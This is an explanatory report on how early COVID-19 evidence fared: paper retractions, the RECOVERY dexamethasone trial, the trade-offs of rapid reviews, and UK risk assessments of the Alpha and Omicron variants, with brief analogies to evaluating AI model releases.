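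The correction took 14 days, but the paper had its main influence within that time. The WHO trial paused for less than two weeks, which delayed the collection of randomised evidence that doctors needed. RECOVERY kept enrolling patients in its hydroxychloroquine arm until June 5, so researchers could test the drug without waiting for the other trials. The FDA's reviewers assessed the *Lancet* paper in late May but dropped it after the retraction, and the agency did not base its June 15 decision on it.

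RECOVERY happened to announce its result on the day of the retraction. The *Lancet* paper was right that the drug did not help hospital patients, but its evidence gave no reason to believe this. Scoring quick findings by whether their conclusions later held up can therefore give credit to an unreliable source that happened to be right.

The errors pointed in opposite directions, so a general suspicion of good news would have caught only the first. The Surgisphere correction took two weeks and the Marseille one almost five years, probably partly because the Surgisphere dispute depended on whether the data could survive an audit, and three of the authors gave up the paper when the data failed that test. In Marseille the patients existed, the dispute was about interpretation, and the lead authors kept defending their work.

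### Peer review and the use of new research in policy

Neither set of peer reviewers prevented publication. The main faults in the Marseille paper were visible in its text, but the reviewers had at most a day to weigh them. The Surgisphere manuscript only summarised the faulty records, so its reviewers could have found the problem only by asking for the data or comparing the totals with official counts.

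Policymakers often treat publication in a journal as a sign of quality. *Coevolution of policy and science during the pandemic* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2021) traced the citations in COVID-19 policy documents and found that the documents drew substantially on recent, peer-reviewed and highly cited papers. Most of this direct use came from international bodies such as the WHO, and national governments relied on science largely through those bodies. A paper could therefore reach many governments quickly even if it was flawed. The *Lancet* paper was recent, peer-reviewed and published in a famous journal, and the WHO acted on it almost at once.

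However, citation counts measure influence imperfectly. A count based on the FDA's authorisation letter of March 28 would have missed the Marseille study, which is named only in the longer account from June. In other documents, officials may cite a study only to support a decision they had already made.

### How often and how quickly journals retract

*Characteristics of Retracted Research Articles About COVID-19 vs Other Topics* (Shi, Abritis and colleagues, 2022) compared 138 retracted COVID-19 studies with 380 retracted medical studies on other subjects, all published since February 2020. Of the COVID-19 studies, 81.9% were withdrawn within six months, compared with 59.7% of the others. One reason for the gap is that 37 of the COVID-19 studies were preprints, which authors can withdraw easily, while the other group contained none. But even if all 37 preprints were withdrawn within six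 months, 76 of the 101 COVID-19 journal articles (75%) were too. Shi and colleagues suggest that COVID-19 research faced more outside scrutiny.

These data end in May 2022, which makes retraction look faster than it is. They could not include a 2020 paper retracted in 2024, such as the Marseille study. Retraction Watch's *Paper recommending vitamin D for COVID-19 retracted* describes a paper that a journal withdrew four years after issuing an expression of concern. Retraction Watch's *Lancet journal retracts COVID-19 metformin paper* describes a drug trial whose researchers reported problems with their own data, and the retraction still took nearly two more years.

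COVID-19 papers do not seem to have been retracted unusually often. Furuse (2024), in *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*, searched PubMed, a large index of medical research, and found 14,717 retractions among 24.5 million papers from 1999 to 2022, or 6.0 in 10,000. Of the retracted papers, 40 were COVID-19 papers from 2020 to 2022. COVID-19 papers were retracted at a lower rate than papers on tuberculosis, hepatitis C or influenza from the same years.

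Furuse warns that all the recent rates are too low, because journals were still investigating many papers when he searched in 2023. If COVID-19 retractions come faster than others, as Shi and colleagues found, his COVID-19 count should be more complete than his count for other papers, which strengthens his conclusion. But Shi and colleagues had already found 101 retracted COVID-19 journal articles by May 2022, so his search evidently missed many.

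These figures don't measure how often papers are wrong, because a journal retracts a paper only after somebody has noticed a problem, reported it and persuaded the authors or editors to act. The Marseille study, for example, would have counted as sound until its retraction in December 2024. Only about one in 1,700 medical papers in Furuse's data had been retracted, whereas van Aert and colleagues and Quinn and colleagues found arithmetic or design faults in a large share of the COVID-19 papers they checked.

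Many retractions also have nothing to do with a wrong result. *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research* (Frampton, Woods and Scott, 2021) examined 46 COVID-19 papers retracted during 2020. Only four retraction notices cited errors in the data or analysis. Another seven papers were duplicates or plagiarism, in several cases because a journal had accidentally published the same article twice, and nine were withdrawn so that the authors could update them. One team withdrew a case report because they had wrongly claimed it was the first account of a pregnant woman dying of COVID-19. A retraction rate can therefore be low even when many papers contain errors, or high because of careful checking.

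### After the retraction

Readers can easily miss a retraction. Frampton and colleagues found no stated reason for 15 of the 46 retractions (33%), and they could not determine how long 20 of the papers (43%) had been available before being retracted. For the rest, the median time to retraction was 45.5 days for journal articles and 10.5 days for preprints. Unmarked copies of the full text or abstract of 27 papers (59%) were still online after the retraction. At least 60 websites carried the original version of an article that linked COVID-19 to 5G mobile networks. In June 2021, the *New England Journal of Medicine* had an editorial on its site that cited the journal's own retracted Surgisphere paper, more than a year after the retraction.

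Scientists cite papers less after they are retracted. In *Self-correction in science*, Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022) compared citations of more than 3,000 retracted papers with those of a similar number of other papers from the same journals and years. They had identified the retracted papers by 2018, so none concerned COVID-19. Citations per retracted paper fell about 60%, from 4.85 per year before retraction to 1.93 per year afterwards, while those of the comparison papers rose from 3.88 to 4.73. Some citations may be warnings, but earlier research that Kühberger and colleagues cite found that well below 10% of citations were critical.

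Papers retracted within two years of publication later received 1.53 citations a year, 70% fewer than the 5.09 for comparison papers. Those retracted after more than two years received 52% fewer than their comparison papers. A slow retraction gives a finding more time to spread and seems to reduce later citations less. An expression of concern may do little in the meantime, since 25 of the 45 citations of the metformin trial came after the journal had issued one.

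Retracted studies have their most serious after-effects when they are included in larger summaries of evidence. Prescrire's *Retracted articles continue to do harm* cites an analysis that found 61 systematic reviews in leading medical journals that included at least one retracted study. Furuse describes a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of several studies, that at first supported the antiparasitic drug ivermectin as a COVID-19 treatment. When researchers removed the retracted and questionable studies, the benefit was no longer statistically significant.

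## The RECOVERY trial and rapid evidence reviews

RECOVERY, the British trial that settled whether hydroxychloroquine helps hospital patients with COVID-19, was itself fast research. Its investigators announced that result 11 weeks after enrolling their first patient. Eleven days later, they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. They worked fast by preparing well and collecting very little data. Rapid reviews summarise existing studies for decision makers in a hurry. Researchers save time on these reviews by leaving out some steps of a full systematic review.

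### How RECOVERY worked

The investigators began drafting the trial's protocol on March 9, 2020, submitted it for approval on March 13 and enrolled the first patient on March 19, four days before the British government announced a lockdown. Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues (2022), who served on the independent committee that monitored the trial's results, report these dates in *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*.

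Ten days was enough because much of the preparation had been done decades earlier. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* (Buccheri, James and colleagues, 2025), written partly by people who worked on RECOVERY, traces the trial's design to ISIS-2, a 1980s trial of heart attack treatments. The ISIS-2 investigators had made enrolling patients easy enough for busy hospitals to do alongside normal care. Every patient in Britain also had a National Health Service (NHS) number, which researchers could use to look up what had happened to each participant in national records.

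RECOVERY is a platform trial, so it tests several treatments at once under one protocol and can add or drop treatments. It began with dexamethasone, hydroxychloroquine, lopinavir/ritonavir and azithromycin. After getting a patient's consent, a doctor filled in a one-page online form with basic facts such as age, other major illnesses and the level of breathing support. The doctor also entered which of the drugs the hospital had and which were suitable for the patient. A website then randomly assigned the patient to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of those drugs.

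The investigators left patients out of the dexamethasone comparison if their doctor thought they definitely needed the drug or definitely should not have it, so everyone in the comparison could have been assigned to either group. The website assigned two patients to usual care for every one it assigned to a given drug, because many usual-care patients could serve as the comparison group for several drugs.

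Hospital staff filled in one more form when the patient went home, died or reached day 28. National records supplied missing data, for example when a patient had moved to another hospital. Staff training took 20 minutes, and the information leaflet for patients was three pages long. The investigators collected no laboratory or virus measurements and did not hide drug assignments from patients or doctors.

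That last omission was a less serious weakness than it would have been if the main outcome had depended on judgement. The main outcome was death from any cause within 28 days, which is much harder to misjudge than the swab result in the Marseille study.

The investigators took the time to recruit a large sample and complete follow-up. In mid-May the trial's steering committee, which could not see the results for each drug, set a target of at least 2,000 patients on dexamethasone and 4,000 on usual care, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a one-fifth drop in deaths. On May 28 the monitoring committee, which could see the results, found 14% fewer deaths with dexamethasone overall but apparent harm to patients who had not needed oxygen. It thought follow-up should be complete before anyone else saw the figures, so the public did not learn the results for another 19 days. The investigators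 also kept the hydroxychloroquine comparison going after the British drug regulator, reacting to the Surgisphere paper, told them to stop enrolling patients in it.

### From the announcement to the final paper

The investigators closed the dexamethasone arm on June 8 and announced the result on June 16, 89 days after the first patient had joined. The RECOVERY trial's *Statement from the Chief Investigators of the Randomised Evaluation of COVid-19 thERapY* (2020) estimated that the drug would prevent one death for about every eight patients treated on ventilators, or every 25 on oxygen alone. The preprint, *Effect of Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19* (2020), followed on June 22. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2020, 2021) published a preliminary report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on July 17 and the final version the following February.

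The table compares the preprint's and the final paper's figures for the share of patients who died within 28 days. The rate ratio is the death rate with dexamethasone divided by the death rate with usual care, adjusted for age, so 0.64 means a 36% lower rate.

| Breathing support at enrolment | Preprint: dexamethasone vs usual care | Preprint: rate ratio (95% CI) | Final: dexamethasone vs usual care | Final: rate ratio (95% CI) |
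|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.0% vs 40.7% | 0.65 (0.51–0.82) | 29.3% vs 41.4% | 0.64 (0.51–0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 21.5% vs 25.0% | 0.80 (0.70–0.92) | 23.3% vs 26.2% | 0.82 (0.72–0.94) |
| None | 17.0% vs 13.2% | 1.22 (0.93–1.61) | 17.8% vs 14.0% | 1.19 (0.92–1.55) |
| All patients | 21.6% vs 24.6% | 0.83 (0.74–0.92) | 22.9% vs 25.7% | 0.83 (0.75–0.93) |

Follow-up was complete for 95% of patients in the preprint and 99.9% in the July report, which included another 73 deaths. These deaths were spread across both groups, so the rate ratio for all patients stayed at 0.83.

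The June 16 announcement appears to contain a reporting error. Its rate ratios by breathing support matched those in the preprint, but its confidence intervals were wider. For patients on ventilators, the interval was 0.48 to 0.88 instead of 0.51 to 0.82. The announcement called these 95% intervals, but the p-values next to them fit 99% intervals much better, so they were probably mislabeled. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug had no effect.) The error made the result look less certain than it was, and the preprint gave the correct intervals six days later.

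Many treatment guidelines had advised against steroids for COVID-19, but British practice changed on the day of the announcement, according to Horby and colleagues. Mahase reported in *Covid-19*, a *BMJ* news article, that all NHS hospitals would receive instructions within 24 hours. The preprint carried the server's standard warning that it "should not be used to guide clinical practice", but the treatment it described was already normal care in Britain by the time it appeared. The WHO recommended steroids for severely ill patients in September.

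If the result had been wrong, it would have had enormous influence before it was corrected. Acting on it was still reasonable because the protocol was public, the trial was large and randomised, and doctors knew the drug's side effects well, not because the statement was detailed.

Outside statisticians published their review on July 2, 16 days after British practice had changed. Morris, Dahly and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical review of Effect of Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19*, called the trial well designed and its evidence the most convincing so far for any treatment of hospital patients. But they found the reporting surprisingly poor. The preprint and the protocol did not explain how the investigators chose the sample size, or how they allowed for the monitoring committee's repeated looks at the data, which increase the chance of mistaking a random fluctuation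 for an effect.

Sandercock and colleagues later answered that second point. The committee would have stopped a comparison early for benefit only if the effect was at least three times its standard error, a measure of chance variation. With a threshold that high, even 20 looks at the data would have added little to the risk of a false positive.

Morris and colleagues also warned readers not to rely too much on the differences between the rows of the table. Breathing support was one of five ways the investigators had planned to divide the patients, and with five divisions, one may look important by chance. If the drug worked equally well for everyone, patients not receiving oxygen would now miss out on its benefit. The final interval for that group runs from 8% fewer deaths to 55% more, so the trial gave no evidence of benefit there but did not establish harm.

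The main result has held up, though with less independent confirmation than one might expect. Horby and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis of seven steroid trials in critically ill patients, including their own, that agreed with them. However, *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients* notes that six other randomised trials had found no difference in deaths, that the pooled result depended heavily on RECOVERY, and that researchers stopped other steroid trials once RECOVERY had reported. The six trials are weak evidence against the drug, since RECOVERY's steering committee had calculated that detecting a one-fifth drop in deaths would take about 6,000 patients. But stopping the other trials did make RECOVERY's result harder to replicate.

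### What rapid reviews leave out

A trial like RECOVERY produces new evidence, but often the evidence already exists and the slow part is finding and judging it. Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, cite an average of 67 weeks from registering a systematic review's protocol to publishing the review. King, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Paper 2*, a guide to performing rapid reviews, say a rapid review usually takes one to four months.

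According to King and colleagues, reviewers most often save that time by narrowing the question to fewer treatments or outcomes. This need not make the answer less accurate, and it resembles what the RECOVERY investigators did. Riskier shortcuts include searching fewer databases, ignoring older studies or those in other languages, and letting one person decide which studies qualify when a full review would use two. Few rapid reviews combine the results statistically. In 2022 there were still no internationally accepted standards for conducting rapid reviews.

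A shortcut that causes reviewers to miss a study can change the combined result, which they often express as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. The odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the comparison group, so a value below 1 means the event was less common with the treatment.

Suppose two trials tested a drug (the numbers are invented). In the larger trial, 20 of 100 treated patients and 30 of 100 untreated patients died. The odds of death are 20/80 = 0.25 and 30/70 = 0.43, so the odds ratio is 0.58. In the smaller trial, 10 of 50 patients died in each group, so the odds ratio is 1.

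A standard way to combine the two trials, the Mantel–Haenszel method, starts with two products for each trial. One is treated deaths times untreated survivors, and the other is treated survivors times untreated deaths, both divided by the number of patients in the trial. The larger trial gives 20 × 70 / 200 = 7 and 80 × 30 / 200 = 12. The smaller one gives 10 × 40 / 100 = 4 and 40 × 10 / 100 = 4. The combined odds ratio is the sum of the first products divided by the sum of the second:

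(7 + 4) / (12 + 4) = 0.69

A reviewer who missed the smaller trial would report an odds ratio of 7/12, or 0.58. This is 15% lower than the ratio with that trial included, so the drug looks better than it should, although both ratios favour it.

### How often shortcuts change the answer

Marshall and colleagues did this kind of calculation for 2,512 meta-analyses from Cochrane, an organisation known for its strict standards for systematic reviews. For each meta-analysis, they computed the combined odds ratio from all the studies, then removed the studies that a given shortcut would have missed and computed it again. In some cases no studies remained, so they could not compute a second odds ratio.

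| Shortcut | Odds ratio changed by 5% or more, or all data lost | Changed by 30% or more | All data lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search PubMed only | 19% | 5% | 4% |
| Only studies from the last 20 years | 29% | 7% | 11% |
| Only trials with at least 50 people | 32% | 7% | 10% |
| Only the largest trial | 66% | 34% | 2% |
| Only trials with at least 200 people | 72% | 10% | 45% |
| Only studies from the last 5 years | 81% | 15% | 49% |

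Searching only PubMed was the least harmful shortcut because PubMed contained 89% of the studies. Using only the largest trial rarely left a reviewer with no data, but it changed the odds ratio by 30% or more in a third of cases. This is arguably more dangerous than losing all the data, because a reviewer who finds one trial may not realize that anything is missing, as a reviewer who finds none would.

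Most of these changes would not have made a good treatment look like a bad one. With a PubMed-only search, 2.6% of the meta-analyses gained or lost statistical significance (most of them lost it), and none switched from a significant benefit to a significant harm or the reverse. The shortcuts did not consistently favour either the treatments or the alternatives. The studies they missed tended to have weaker methods, so the quick reviews may occasionally have given the better answer.

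However, the 19% figure is probably too low for real searches. Marshall and colleagues assumed that a reviewer would find every relevant study in PubMed. They cite an analysis of 120 reviews in which MEDLINE, PubMed's main component, contained 92% of the relevant articles but the reviewers' searches found only 73%.

Smaller studies have looked at whether shortcuts change a review's conclusion, which is when a changed number matters most. Marshall and colleagues describe a re-analysis of 60 Cochrane reviews in which the conclusion was likely to change in 8% to 27% of cases, depending on the shortcut. The lowest rate came from a fairly thorough search that used three databases and a manual check of reference lists. They also describe a comparison of 16 rapid reviews with full reviews on the same topics, in which two of the rapid reviews had importantly different conclusions.

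In practice, rapid reviews usually combine several shortcuts. Affengruber, Wagner and colleagues (2020), in *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening*, tested a short PubMed search together with a single screener. They chose three Cochrane reviews still in progress, two on cancer drugs and one on cash payments to poor households, and had three people independently carry out a rapid version of each. They then showed the Cochrane authors how the evidence would look with only the studies each person had found.

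The conclusion would have stayed the same in seven of the nine cases, although with less certainty in three of these, all on prostate cancer. In the other two, both on cash payments, it would no longer have been possible to draw any conclusion. The search had found all or nearly all of the cancer studies but only 7 of the 21 on cash payments, because PubMed did not cover the rest.

The single screeners missed a median of 31% of the relevant studies in the prostate cancer and cash payment reviews, compared with an average of 5% in an earlier study cited by King and colleagues. One screener kept only four of the ten prostate cancer trials, but the conclusion stayed the same.

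The rapid reviewers also had far less to read, with about 200 abstracts for prostate cancer compared with the Cochrane team's 19,380. But nine reviews on three topics are too few to give a reliable error rate, and the test somewhat favored the rapid reviews. The Cochrane authors had supplied a few key studies to start the search, and they already knew the full answer when they judged whether the partial evidence supported it.

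### How much error decision makers accept

Wagner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2017), in *Trading certainty for speed*, surveyed 325 users of such reviews, mostly health officials and people who write treatment guidelines. Respondents considered three hypothetical decisions about whether to adopt an expensive new drug, a vaccine, and newer versions of a common heart drug. They were to assume that a full review would take 18 months and certainly be right, while a rapid review would take three months. They then marked the highest risk of a wrong answer they would accept from the rapid review, on a scale from 0 to 50%.

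The median was 10%, and the middle half of the answers lay between 5% and 15%. For the heart drugs the median was 6.5%, perhaps because older drugs were already available. Individual answers covered the whole scale. The respondents were not a random sample, and people might answer differently with a real deadline and real patients.

Whether rapid reviews meet the 10% standard depends on what counts as a wrong answer. Every shortcut that Marshall and colleagues tested fails if a 5% shift in the odds ratio counts, but searching PubMed alone comes close, at just over 10%, if only a 20% shift or a complete loss of data counts. The respondents were presumably thinking of wrong conclusions, so the re-analysis of 60 reviews is the fairest comparison. Its range of 8% to 27% means that only the most careful shortcuts pass. A review that fails may still be better than nothing for an official who has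 to decide next week, but the official should know which steps the reviewers skipped.

### Why RECOVERY lost so little accuracy

The RECOVERY investigators cut work that barely affected their main result, such as laboratory tests and long forms. They kept random assignment, large numbers of patients, a fixed outcome and nearly complete follow-up, which made the result trustworthy. Rapid reviewers often cut back on searching for studies and on having a second person assess them, and a review's accuracy depends directly on both. The difference in accuracy therefore probably comes more from what each group left out than from how fast it worked.

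The comparison is not entirely fair to rapid reviews. Researchers have checked thousands of meta-analyses, whereas RECOVERY is one trial that people remember because it succeeded. An error rate can't be estimated from a single success. Still, the wider record of COVID-19 trials is consistent with RECOVERY's success, since few of them changed their main conclusion after the preprint.

RECOVERY also does not show that one large trial can replace a review. Only 18% of the meta-analyses that Marshall and colleagues examined included a trial with 1,000 or more participants, so the largest trial on most medical questions is far smaller than RECOVERY's comparison of 6,425 patients.

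RECOVERY's speed also depended on conditions that few researchers have. *Additional consensus recommendations for conducting complex innovative trials of oncology agents* lists a sudden surge in patients, hospital research staff who could drop other work, drugs with known side effects, and an outcome that took only 28 days to measure. TASTE, a Swedish-led trial in heart attack patients, was at least as simple, and Buccheri and colleagues describe how its investigators took nearly all their data from an existing national register. They still needed almost three years to enrol 7,244 people, while RECOVERY enrolled 11,303 in under 12 weeks.

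Finally, a trial prepared in advance answers only the question its designers built it to answer, and so does a test of an AI model prepared before the model's release. RECOVERY showed that 6 milligrams of dexamethasone a day helped hospital patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. It did not study people at home, and Horby and colleagues cautioned against applying the result to other respiratory viruses. The result also did not show whether a larger dose would work better, so the investigators had to set up a new randomised comparison. They found that higher doses harmed patients who were short of oxygen but not on ventilatory support, according to *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)*.

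## The first risk assessments of the Alpha and Omicron variants

Scientists had no trial prepared in advance to show what a new coronavirus variant would do, so they used routine tests and hospital records to work out how fast it spread, whether it evaded existing immunity and how ill it made people. Of the pandemic cases, this one is the most similar to the release of an AI model, because people have days to judge what has changed in a new version of something familiar. British scientists dated their assessments of Alpha and Omicron and usually stated their confidence, so the assessments can be scored against later findings.

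### How fast Alpha spread

Britain reported Alpha to the World Health Organization on December 14, 2020, having detected 1,108 cases by the day before (WHO, 2020). On December 18, NERVTAG (2020), a committee that advises the British government on new respiratory viruses, considered the evidence in a two-hour call. Genetic sequences suggested that Alpha's growth rate was 71% higher than that of other variants (95% confidence interval: 67% to 75%). Areas with more Alpha also had a higher reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Two other measurements suggested that people with Alpha carried more virus, although the committee noted that one of these measurements can change with the stage of an epidemic.

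A variant can also become common by luck, for instance if it reaches a busy region first. The committee noted that earlier variants had spread without a clear advantage when cases were low, whereas Alpha became dominant when cases were high and kept growing during a national lockdown. It had "moderate confidence" that Alpha was substantially more transmissible. It drew no conclusion about severity or immune escape, because it knew of only four deaths in about 1,000 cases and four probable reinfections among 915 people, and had no comparable figures for other variants.

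The government tightened restrictions in the worst-affected parts of London and south-east England on December 20 and imposed a national lockdown on January 5. In March, Davies, Abbott and colleagues (2021) published the main peer-reviewed estimate in *Science*, in a paper titled *Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2*. They concluded that Alpha was 43% to 90% more transmissible than the older virus.

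In one calculation, Davies and colleagues estimated Alpha's transmissibility from its growth in case counts, which can be observed directly, and an assumption about the time between infections. Alpha's growth rate was 0.104 per day higher than that of the previously dominant lineage. They assumed that 5.5 days pass on average between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. Over that time the advantage multiplies to e^(0.104 × 5.5) = 1.77, so each person with Alpha infected 77% more people. If the gap were four days, the same growth advantage would give only 52%.

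The committee's 71% was therefore a good estimate with a misleadingly narrow interval. The interval allowed only for chance in one analysis, whereas six analyses of British data by Davies and colleagues gave central estimates from 43% to 83%. METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol had the same weakness, because it didn't account for the choice of what to count as success. Some readers also confused growth with transmissibility. For example, *Introduction and transmission of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7, Alpha variant, in Denmark* describes the committee's figure as a 71% increase in transmissibility, and cites later estimates from 29% to 130%.

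The committee expected better data on deaths and reinfections within a week, but waiting for it would probably not have changed the decision to tighten restrictions. Later studies confirmed that Alpha spread faster and also found that it was deadlier, so the government would have had the same reasons to act. It would also have had more Alpha cases to control, because with a growth advantage of 0.104 per day, Alpha was doubling relative to the older lineage about every seven days.

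### How deadly Alpha was

Public Health England at first found no difference in deaths. It had matched 92,207 people who probably had Alpha with the same number who had other variants. Among those followed for at least 28 days, 25 people with Alpha and 26 of the others had died, a risk ratio of 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.73). On January 19 it linked the full matched group to newer death records and counted 104 deaths among people with Alpha and 65 among the others, a risk ratio of 1.65 (1.21 to 2.25).

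In *Note on B.1.1.7 severity*, Horby, Huntley and colleagues (2021) presented this result and analyses from three universities to the government's scientific advisers on January 21. The estimated increase in the risk of death ranged from 29% to 91%. They concluded that there was a "realistic possibility" that Alpha was deadlier, a phrase that Public Health Ontario's *Review of "NERVTAG Paper on COVID-19 variant of concern B.1.1.7"* (2021) translates as 40% to 50% confidence.

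That caution was reasonable, because the four teams had used different methods on largely the same data. Those data covered only about 8% of COVID-19 deaths in the period, and a bias in them could have misled every team. Horby and colleagues also reported no sign of higher death rates among hospital patients, though the most reliable comparison included only 32 people with Alpha. They added that a deadlier variant might send more people to hospital without raising the death rate there.

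The prime minister mentioned the finding at a press briefing the next day, as Mahase reported. The chief scientific adviser said that 13 or 14 in 1,000 infected men aged 60 might die, compared with 10 in 1,000 with the original virus. England was already in lockdown, so the finding came too late to affect that decision. By February 11 the committee had more data and had changed its wording, calling a higher risk of hospitalisation and death "likely", according to i-Base's *UK variant B.1.1.7 linked to higher risk of death and hospitalisation* (2021).

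Later estimates fell in the middle of the January range. *Increased mortality in community-tested cases* (Davies, Jarvis and colleagues, 2021) found a 55% higher risk of death (39% to 72%), and *Case fatality risk of the SARS-CoV-2 variant of concern* (2021) found a 67% higher risk (34% to 109%). In hindsight "realistic possibility", meaning a 40% to 50% chance, looks too weak, but it would take a long series of such judgments, not one outcome, to show whether they were well calibrated.

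In this case the quick note was a better guide to severity than the peer-reviewed *Science* paper that appeared six weeks later. The paper's model, which used data up to December 24, showed no clear change in the risk of death. The researchers warned that they would not expect to see one so early, but a reader who relied on the paper instead of the committee's note would have had older information.

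### Separate ratings with stated confidence

British officials had a standard format for these judgments by the time Omicron appeared. Public Health England's *Risk assessment framework for SARS-CoV-2 variants* (2021) gave separate scales for transmissibility, severity, immunity after infection, vaccines and drugs. Assessors also stated their confidence in each answer. Low confidence meant that the evidence was scarce or poor, or that experts disagreed. Moderate confidence could rest on analogy with earlier variants or on consistent results not published in a journal. High confidence required several reliable sources, verification and agreement among experts.

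The colour shows how dangerous a property looks, and the confidence level shows how strong the evidence is. A single score could not express a red rating with low confidence, which means that a property looks dangerous but the evidence is thin. Evaluators could rate AI models in the same way. The May 2021 scale was flawed because it partly mixed danger with strength of evidence. For vaccines, a worrying mutation put a variant on the second of four steps, laboratory evidence put it on the third and frequent vaccine failures put it on the fourth, so a variant could move up just because scientists had learned more about it.

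The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which replaced Public Health England in 2021, published its first Omicron ratings on December 3 in *Risk assessment for SARS-CoV-2 variant* (2021). The table shows that assessment and four later revisions. Each entry gives the colour and then the confidence level.

| Question | Dec 3 | Dec 8 | Dec 15 | Dec 22 | Jan 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth advantage | Not rated separately | Red, high | Red, high | Red, high | Red, high |
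| Transmissibility | Amber, low | Amber, low | Amber, low | Amber, low | Amber, low |
| Immune evasion | Red, low | Red, moderate | Red, high | Red, high | Red, high |
| Severity | Insufficient data | Insufficient data | Insufficient data | Green, low | Adults: green, high. Children: amber, low |

### Omicron's growth and immune escape

South African scientists reported Omicron on November 24, 2021, from samples collected ten days earlier. Omicron, like Alpha, has a mutation that makes one part of a common PCR test fail. Delta, then the dominant variant, lacks this mutation, so laboratories could count probable Omicron cases from ordinary test results without sequencing the virus. *Early assessment of the clinical severity of the SARS-CoV-2 omicron variant* (Wolter, Jassat and colleagues, 2022) found this failure in 2 of 63 positive samples at the start of October and in 21,978 of 22,455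 two months later.

England had only 22 confirmed Omicron cases when UKHSA first assessed the variant, according to the agency's *Technical Briefing 30*. Five days later, UKHSA had high confidence in Omicron's growth advantage and expected it to displace Delta. By the week of January 10, Omicron made up more than 99% of sequenced cases in England.

The December 8 revision also separated growth from transmissibility. A variant may spread faster because it passes more easily between people, or because it can infect people who were immune to its predecessor. UKHSA knew within days that Omicron was spreading faster, but after six weeks, on January 12, it still had low confidence about transmissibility and so could not fully explain the faster spread.

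Immune escape took a little longer to establish than growth. The first red rating relied mostly on Omicron's mutations, experience with earlier variants and an early analysis from South Africa. By December 15, UKHSA had raised its confidence to high, based on antibody tests from several laboratories, data on vaccine effectiveness and an observed rise in reinfections.

The size of the effect was less certain. On December 16, *Growth, population distribution and immune escape of Omicron in England* (Ferguson, Ghani and colleagues at Imperial College London, 2021) estimated that the risk of reinfection was 5.41 times as high with Omicron as with Delta (4.87 to 6.00). An earlier study had found that past infection cut the risk of catching the virus by 85%, leaving 15% of the original risk. Multiplying that 15% by 5.41 gives 81%, which leaves 19% protection. The next day, UKHSA's *SARS-CoV-2 variants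 of concern and variants under investigation in England* (2021) estimated that the risk was about three times as high, which by the same calculation would leave 55% protection. Both estimates supported a red rating, but they imply very different numbers of people at risk.

### Omicron's severity

Ferguson and colleagues also looked for a difference in severity and found none, but their data included only 24 hospital attendances with Omicron. The odds ratio for attendance, compared with Delta, was 0.95, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.47, so the odds might have been as much as 39% lower or 47% higher. In the discussion they noted that hospital data were "still very limited", but in the summary they wrote that the results suggested "at most limited changes in severity". This was overreach, because the interval allowed for a large change. In *Modeling suggests rapid spread of omicron in England*,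 Head and Van Elsland (2021) went further, describing Omicron in a headline as having the "same severity as delta". On December 20, Ferguson and colleagues corrected several reporting errors, including two swapped columns, but none affected the severity estimate.

Six days after that report, the same group had data on about 200 attendances and now found a lower risk, in *Hospitalisation risk for Omicron cases in England* (Ferguson, Ghani and colleagues, 2021). UKHSA published its own estimates the next day, and the forum thread *COVID-19 Coronavirus current events* quotes them. The Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team's *Omicron* (2022) updated the analysis on January 5.

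*Comparative analysis of the risks of hospitalisation and death* (Nyberg, Ferguson and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest later comparison, covering 1.5 million cases. It is only a partly independent check, because several of the same scientists used the same national records. The table gives each team's estimate of the risk with Omicron relative to Delta, though definitions of admission differ somewhat between the rows.

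| Date and team | Any hospital attendance | Admission | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 16, Imperial | 0.95 (0.61–1.47) | – | – |
| Dec 22, Imperial | 0.75 (0.70–0.81) | 0.55 (0.51–0.59) | – |
| Dec 23, UKHSA | 0.62 (0.55–0.69) | 0.38 (0.30–0.50) | – |
| Jan 5, Imperial | 0.62 (0.58–0.67) | 0.35 (0.30–0.42) | 0.38 (0.20–0.72) |
| April 2022, Nyberg and colleagues | 0.56 (0.54–0.58) | 0.41 (0.39–0.43) | 0.31 (0.26–0.37) |

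Imperial's December 22 estimates had the right direction but were too cautious, and their intervals excluded the later values, which fell within UKHSA's wider intervals. The team corrected its mistaken December 16 reading in only six days because it kept repeating its analysis as data arrived.

South African data had also correctly suggested that Omicron was less severe. Wolter and colleagues found that 2.4% of people with probable Omicron infections entered hospital, against 12.8% of people with other infections in the same two months. After adjustment, the odds of admission were 80% lower for Omicron. They warned that earlier infections and vaccination probably explained part of the difference, so other countries could not assume the same reduction.

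Earlier immunity can make a new variant look mild even if it is just as dangerous. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that about 40% of Omicron cases and 8% of Delta cases were reinfections, most of them unrecorded, and that a reinfection carried 0.43 times the risk of a first infection. If the two variants were equally severe, the average risk would be 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.43 = 0.77 for Omicron and 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.43 = 0.95 for Delta, so Omicron would look 19% milder. When the team corrected for unrecorded infections, its estimate of Omicron's risk of hospital attendance relative to Delta's rose from 0.75 to 0.89. Across all its analyses, the reduction in risk shrank to between roughly 0% and 30%.

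Vaccines distorted the comparison in the opposite direction because they protected less well against Omicron, which partly hid how much milder the virus itself was. Among unvaccinated people, Nyberg and colleagues estimated a relative risk of hospital admission of 0.30, against 0.41 for everyone. On December 22, UKHSA had said that a milder virus and prior infection had probably both contributed, but that it could not confidently separate their effects. This was a fair summary of what was known at the time.

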